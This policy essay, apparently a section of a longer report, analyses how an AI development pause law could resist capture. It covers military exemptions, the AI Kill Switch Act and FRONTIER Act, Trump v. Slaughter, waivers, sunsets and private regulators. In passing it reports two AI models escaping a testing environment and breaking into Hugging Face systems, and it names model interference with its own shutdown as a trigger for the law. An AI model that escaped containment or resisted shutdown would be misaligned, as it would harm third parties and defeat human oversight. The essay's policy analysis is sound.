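A pause that exempted the military could create that kind of exclusive access by law. Today a president who misused a frontier model would face opponents with models nearly as good. If only the military moved ahead for a year, Congress, the courts, journalists and state governments might have nothing comparable. Forethought recommends that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also advises against putting all AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

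Whether the exemption makes a pause worse than no law depends on how two dangers compare. Let $a$ be the risk of an AI catastrophe without a pause, $r$ the share of that risk that remains because the military continues, and $p$ the additional risk of a seizure of power. If the risks are small enough to add together, the pause does more harm than good when

$$p > (1 - r)a.$$

Suppose the risk without a pause is 10% and the military programme preserves six-tenths of it ($r = 0.6$). The pause then removes 4 percentage points of risk, and is worse than no law if it adds more than 4 points to the risk of a seizure of power. If the military took greater risks than the civilian labs, $r$ could be above 1, and the pause would do harm even without a coup.

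Nobody knows these numbers, but they help explain why people who all fear AI can disagree about an exemption. Those who think the danger comes mostly from labs racing each other may expect a single military programme to be slower and more careful. It would probably also protect its models better against theft. Those who fear tyranny will assign a high value to $p$, particularly if they distrust the sitting president.

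Many supporters of a pause would avoid the choice by binding governments too. In a 2023 Time article calling for a worldwide halt, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that "there can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". In 2025, researchers at the institute published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and have inspectors monitor large collections of chips. Because countries would be the parties, the agreement would bind their armed forces. A domestic law could do the same by defining "person" to include federal agencies, but Sanders and Casar's summary of their superintelligence bill includes no such definition.

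A pause that covered the military would be harder to enforce than to write into law. Large data centres use so much electricity that a government would struggle to hide one completely, but outsiders can't easily tell what a military data centre is computing. Congress can refuse to fund an American programme, and a few of its members can examine secret budgets. To check foreign programmes, the United States would have to rely on inspections or its own spies.

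Defence officials reply that the United States can't stop while its rivals continue. Harrigan's amendment reflects this fear, since it would set up a team to monitor China's progress in military AI and a secret programme to develop countermeasures. An American statute would not bind the Chinese army, and a country that fell far behind might be unable to defend against cyberattacks that only a newer model could detect. Hegseth has also complained about limits on use, saying the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

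The argument from foreign competition is serious, but it also counts against pausing civilian labs. The Pentagon gets its best models from those labs, so a long pause on them would weaken American defence even if the armed forces were exempt. Amodei gives much the same reason for opposing a general pause. Someone who finds the argument convincing should probably oppose any pause that China does not join. To justify exempting only the military, they would also have to claim that a government programme could keep up with foreign rivals without the civilian industry. It could perhaps do so by absorbing that industry's people and chips, but this would create the concentration of power that Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

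## Design choices that make capture more or less likely

Some parts of a pause law are more vulnerable to capture than others. The table below includes both gains that somebody has already made and gains that a bill or proposal would bring if Congress enacted it.

| Case | Who gained, or would gain | Through which piece of the law | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's two AI bills | Owners of finished data centres; the president | Freeze on construction; lifting condition | None, and neither bill is law |
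| Virus research pause, 2014–17 | Scientists with excepted projects, and NIH as their funder | Exceptions and the definition, both in the funder's hands | Unproven |
| The labs' own proposals | Whichever lab the chosen rule restricts last | Threshold; choice of evaluators | Plausible motives only |
| Tobacco law, 2009 | Philip Morris and Lorillard | Menthol exemption; grandfather clause | Strong for menthol, weak for the grandfather clause |
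| Order against Anthropic, June 2026 | The administration; OpenAI for a few weeks | Order to one company; list of trusted partners | Unproven while the records stay closed |
| Broadcast licences | The president's party | Licence renewals and merger approvals | Strong for the ABC review, circumstantial for Nixon |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | The armed forces | Liaison committee; secrecy rules | Strong for influence, weak for a departure from the Act's purpose |
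| Military exemptions | EU governments; the Pentagon; OpenAI | National security exclusion; power to blacklist suppliers | Mixed: EU governments had a treaty reason, and US courts disagree about Anthropic |

Philip Morris, the War Department and the EU's national governments all helped write the laws that later served them. In the virus research pause, the broadcasting disputes and the June order, officials instead used discretion they already had. Capture in the drafting tends to last, because undoing it takes another vote. Menthol cigarettes, for example, have kept their exemption under presidents of both parties. Officials can reverse their own decisions much faster, but those decisions are harder to see than an exemption in a statute, which anyone can read. A broadcaster may never admit that it dropped a guest to protect its licence.

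Drafting and discretion also benefited different groups. Legislators used drafting to reward groups they needed, such as a cigarette company whose support could get a bill passed, while discretion mostly helped whoever held it.

The strength of the evidence partly depends on which records have become public. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal papers, and a Senate investigation revealed Nixon's tapes. Nobody has comparable records for 2026, so the weaker conclusions about recent cases don't show that those cases involved less capture.

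Most of the safeguards below take discretion away from officials, so Congress has to settle more questions in the statute, where lobbyists have the most influence. But lobbyists have to win there in public, and a company that loses can't try again every week with a different official.

Two House bills from July 2026 already contain some of these safeguards. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a dangerous incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced, is narrower than the draft he and Trahan published in June. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It went to two House committees on 23 July,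 according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both bills would let an official stop a lab, though neither is a general pause. They will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

### Binding the government by name

Congress can close the gap in the word "person" with a single definition that includes the government, as it did in 1946. The two July bills leave the government out. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so danger from a military model would not count if the military acted lawfully. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, which excludes government laboratories.

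A definition alone is not enough, because the usual penalties don't work on an agency. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute the Pentagon, and a fine would only move public money from one account to another. Foushee's amendment to the defence bill takes a better approach by denying money for the forbidden work. Officials who spend funds against an express prohibition break federal law themselves.

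The 1946 Act bound the Army but let the president authorise weapons work, and the stockpile grew to more than 31,000 warheads. A clause that binds the armed forces "unless the president determines otherwise" would probably restrain only programmes the president didn't want.

The clause has a serious drawback for anyone who fears foreign rivals, because the country would give up its most secure way of keeping pace with them. It would also turn the defence committees against the bill, which might then not pass.

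### A short uniform rule or permission case by case

If a law stops every training run above a fixed threshold and lets nobody grant exceptions, there is no permission for labs to seek or officials to sell. Nixon and Carr could put pressure on broadcasters because the broadcasters needed approval for licences and mergers.

However, a uniform rule also stops large training runs that might have taught researchers how to make models safer. It can still favour some labs over others. In the example of the three invented labs, the leader prefers a complete stop and the second-placed lab prefers a ceiling.

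Companies also have to be able to apply the rule to themselves. The 2014 virus pause had a clear purpose, but it covered experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous, so NIH had to judge each project. A lab can calculate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, but not whether the resulting model will beat people at "most" tasks. The Sanders-Casar superintelligence bill contains both kinds of threshold, and its prison terms would be much less open to abuse if they applied only to the measurable one.

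### Thresholds that update by formula

The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in money. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, the line rises without anybody deciding to move it. At the prices used earlier for the start-up example ($2 an hour for an H100 chip, halving every two years), the number of operations a company can perform before the law applies is roughly

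$$T(t) = 7 \times 10^{25} \times 2^{t/2},$$

where $t$ is in years. The line would reach almost $3 \times 10^{26}$ after four years, and a start-up with $5 million to spend would never cross it. This answers David Sacks's complaint that a fixed threshold eventually catches small companies.

The formula has a weakness, because training methods improve as well. Ball estimates that better methods and cheaper hardware together cut the price of a given ability by about a factor of ten within a year. A developer could therefore match this year's $100 million model next year for around $10 million, far below the line. This is a serious problem if any model at that level can help someone make a biological weapon, though it hardly matters if the law is meant to slow the newest models.

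The bill then weakens its formula by requiring the secretary of homeland security to redefine the covered companies and systems every year, which gives lobbyists an annual chance to influence the definitions.

The FRONTIER Act sets its initial threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and lets a new under secretary of commerce raise it but never lower it. The under secretary has to consider improvements in efficiency, yet these are often a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a lab build a dangerous model with less computation. The one-way power protects start-ups from creeping regulation. It also provides an easy route to what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, because an official friendly to the labs can release them from the law and a worried successor can't reverse this.

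The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties depend on both revenue and spending. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A lab with $10 billion from investors and no customers would have neither set of duties, although the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

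### No orders against one company without published reasons

The June order is the clearest argument for this safeguard. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not explain which uses in military intelligence the models made possible. War on the Rocks blames this on the lack of any "trusted, standardized process" for checking the claim against the models. Published reasons would let rivals, courts and Congress see whether officials treat similar models alike.

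The two July bills handle such orders differently.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | After a "covered incident", such as a model's interference with its own shutdown | When a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| How long an order lasts | No expiry date | At most 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
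| Who sees the reasons | Congress | Congress within 3 days; the public once an order is final |
| Review inside the government | Petition within 48 hours; no answer in 5 days counts as refusal | Hearing, with a ruling within 30 days of the request |
| Review in court | Federal appeals court in Washington, with no deadline for a ruling | Federal district court in Washington, normally only once an order is final |
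| Other federal powers | Unchanged | Not available on the same ground |

If the FRONTIER Act had been law in June, Lutnick would first have had to offer Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw, or explain in writing why the danger could not wait. Congressional committees would have received his preliminary reasons by 15 June. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information he relied on, and he would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A technical assessment might have addressed a security executive's objection, quoted by the Cato Institute, that what Fable revealed was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

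However, the bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so the secretary can avoid the requirement by publishing none. The public would see final orders and the reasons for withdrawing an order, but a temporary order that expired could stay secret.

The bill also makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Another secretary could cite the same danger, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was really a substantial part of the reason.

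The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order, because a user getting past a model's safeguards does not count as a covered incident. But it wouldn't have prevented the order either, because it does not change export law. Its exemption for events during "structured testing" is another weakness. The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A company in that position could argue that the whole event was part of a test and therefore exempt.

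Publishing reasons that describe a flaw in detail helps hackers. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary remove such details if the published version describes and justifies the removal.

### Judicial review that arrives in time

An appeal protects a company only if the judge rules before the damage is done. The ruling for ABC came too late, three weeks after the midterms. Anthropic did better against the Pentagon, winning a temporary block from a San Francisco court 17 days after it sued.

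Under the FRONTIER Act, no judge could have ruled so quickly. Courts could not review a temporary order until the secretary replaced it with a final one. A repeat of the 18-day June shutdown could therefore begin and end without any court considering it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether a company could use that exception to argue that one order punished it for criticising the government, the argument Anthropic won with in San Francisco.

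The sponsors' reason for the delay is that a judge who misunderstood the evidence could restore access to a model that someone was about to use to attack a power grid. Congress could reduce that risk and still allow early review by letting a court examine a temporary order within days, while keeping the order in force until the court rules.

### Narrow waivers that expire

In the 2014 pause on virus research, the agency that funded the research granted its own exceptions, with no fixed expiry. A better waiver clause would define the grounds narrowly, give the decision to someone who doesn't fund or buy the work, and require every waiver to be published with the company's name. Gillibrand's bill on military AI has the strictest terms, because a waiver for an autonomous weapon would need a vote of Congress and would end after three years. But Congress is too slow for an emergency, and a vaccine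 developer might need an answer within a week.

An expiry date stops a temporary permission from becoming permanent by neglect, but it also means the company has to ask for renewal. Broadcasters had to renew their licences every three years under Nixon, compared with every eight now, so stations then had to worry more often about displeasing the president. A company with a six-month AI waiver would have that worry almost constantly. One solution is to let a waiver cover a single project and end with it, without renewal. A company that wanted another waiver would have to apply for a different project on the published grounds.

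### Who lifts the pause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The department that promotes AI exports, the Pentagon and the labs all have a stake in when a pause ends. The traditional American solution would have been an independent commission whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave members of the Atomic Energy Commission that protection.

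The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of the legal basis for such commissions. In March 2025 Trump had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it.

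An AI commission would almost certainly exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counts making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in court as executive power. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that the Court left open whether some functions outside the executive branch might be exempt from the *Slaughter* rule, but stopping companies from training models is unlikely to be one of them.

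Congress can create a commission with several members, but its members would be as easy for the president to fire as the head of the Sanders-Casar department. The choice between a commission and a cabinet department therefore matters less than it did. Commissioners can still disagree in public, as Anna Gomez did at the FCC, though her dissents did not stop Carr.

The Congressional Research Service suggests procedural rules as a partial substitute. For example, Congress could create a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party and require four votes to grant a waiver or end the pause early, so at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. If the president fired the two members of the other party, the remaining three could not reach four votes until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

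This works only if the four-vote rule applies to permissions and not to enforcement. Otherwise, the president could disable the pause by firing two people. The rule would also let a president who liked the pause prolong it by leaving seats empty, so the law would need an end date.

Senate confirmation is another remaining check, but the FRONTIER Act does not require it for the under secretary who would run most of the system. The secretary of commerce alone would make that appointment. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's broad language might also give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them. If so, a president could try to replace the engineers who test models as well as the officials who read the results.

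Congress could also keep the decision to lift the pause for itself. It could ask GAO, its own auditor, for a public finding and then vote, but it could not let GAO's finding end the pause automatically. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave GAO's head an executive task, because Congress can remove that official. Congress also might not vote in time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing industrial nuclear information until Congress made a required declaration, which it never did.

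### Sunset dates

A sunset date ends a law, or part of one, unless Congress renews it. The date protects against groups that would like a pause to last after the danger has passed, such as a lab with the best model on sale or professions that compete with AI. These groups would have to win a new vote instead of just blocking a repeal. The Sanders moratorium on data centres has no end date, so blocking a repeal would be enough to keep it.

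A one-year sunset lets labs wait out the pause. A company that knows the pause is due to end on 1 January can spend the year preparing to train and lobbying against renewal. Unless the law is renewed, the pause will end on that date even if no one has learned to control the models. The officials behind the 2014 virus pause expected to finish their new policy in under a year, but they took more than three. A one-year sunset would have ended that pause before the policy existed.

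*Slaughter* gives Congress another reason to set an end date for any power it gives officials. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in a separate opinion that a president would probably veto a law that took such power back, so Congress might need two-thirds of each house to recover it. If the power expires, the president needs Congress to renew it. The power to grant waivers could end before the pause does, so that officials could not keep trading permissions until the pause's last day.

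### Limits on staff moving between agency and labs

An official who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to regulate it leniently, even if the lab offers nothing. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can still take a job at a company they regulated. A pause law could make officials wait two years before taking such a job, and require officials and outside evaluators to sell any shares in AI companies.

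A waiting period makes evaluators harder to recruit. On Karpf's figures, an evaluator might earn $80,000 while a lab paid $400,000 for the same skills. Waiting two years to join a lab would then cost the evaluator $640,000, and many good candidates would refuse the job. The law could use fees on the labs to pay evaluators more, as the FDA does with its tobacco staff, or it could let people move freely from labs to the agency but restrict moves back. The second option would bring in expertise, but also friendships and habits of thought from the labs, which a waiting period does not remove.

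None of the eight cases shows an official changing a decision to get a job. The nearest evidence is Beim's finding that the New York Fed's bank supervisors were too deferential, and he was describing current employees. Limits on later jobs would probably help less than giving evaluators their own access to evidence and a duty to publish. Protecting employees who report problems would also help. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, notes that the June draft had strong whistleblower protections and the new bill has none, although the bill creates a confidential channel for reports.

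### Bans, licences and private regulators

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI favour plain prohibitions, chiefly because they think advanced AI could kill everyone. The risk of capture is a separate reason for prohibitions, since nobody can buy, trade or withhold a permission that doesn't exist. The broadcasting cases strongly support this argument.

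A prohibition is harder to bend once it is in force, provided its terms are measurable, but no harder while Congress is writing it. The ban on flavoured cigarettes exempted menthol from the start, even though it was a plain prohibition. The virus pause was close to a prohibition on new funding, but NIH could release a project by deciding that the definition did not cover it. A ban also leaves prosecutors to choose whom to charge, which matters if every leading lab may be in breach. Even committed supporters of a ban accept some discretion in practice. ControlAI, for example, endorsed the Kill Switch Act, which depends on an official's judgement about incidents.

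Licensing has the opposite strengths. An agency can let harmless work continue, so fewer companies have reason to demand an exemption, and it can correct a badly chosen threshold. But officials can favour particular firms each time they decide an application, and delay alone can protect incumbents, as it did when the FDA faced more than 3,000 tobacco reports. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from requiring their own approvals or audits for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. This restriction does not seem to cover a state law that forbade large training runs, so states might find it easier to ban frontier training than to license it.

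Others would divide the regulator's work among several bodies, which leaves interest groups no single office to pressure. In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies that set safety standards and audit any lab that chooses to join. In return, a certified lab is protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. But Congress would appoint some of the commission's members, and the Supreme Court has not allowed Congress to appoint officials with executive power since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). A federal version would therefore need a different design. An optional scheme also can't produce a pause, because a lab that wants to keep training can decline to join.

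In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make a biological weapon, and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose a regulator.

A regulator may be lenient to please its clients. Hadfield and Clark accept this risk, and rely on governments to measure results and revoke licences. They also concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. The frontier is nearly that small. If there are six labs and each regulator needs three clients, the market has room for two regulators, and each would lose a third of its business if one client left. The model is attractive partly because a government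 could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With only six labs, that advantage disappears, because the government could watch the labs directly.

The industry codes of 1933 show the risk of letting companies shape their own rules, though independent regulators are not trade associations. Hadfield and Clark give a cautionary example closer to independent regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight.

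The FRONTIER Act contains a modest version of this idea. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess it at least every six months. These auditors would have access to unredacted records and send their reports to the government and the lab at the same time, so a lab could not keep the main evidence from officials as Anthropic kept METR's from the public. Auditors could lose their licences if a model they had approved proved unsafe, and GAO would report every year on their independence. But the lab would still choose and pay its auditor, and the bill would shield auditors from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, much as rating agencies were shielded.

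Some critics distrust any new powers, or at least licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June order the mandatory preclearance that Trump's own executive order had disclaimed. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. The essay opposes licensing, which it suspects Anthropic would welcome, but still asks Congress for a law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

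The June order was an exercise of arbitrary power under existing law, which makes it a poor argument for leaving the law as it is. Lutnick acted under export law and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under procurement laws, so neither needed a pause statute. Someone who wants the government to have less power over AI companies would have to repeal or narrow these older powers as well as oppose new ones. Congress could do part of this without a pause by enacting the FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal powers together with a faster route to court.
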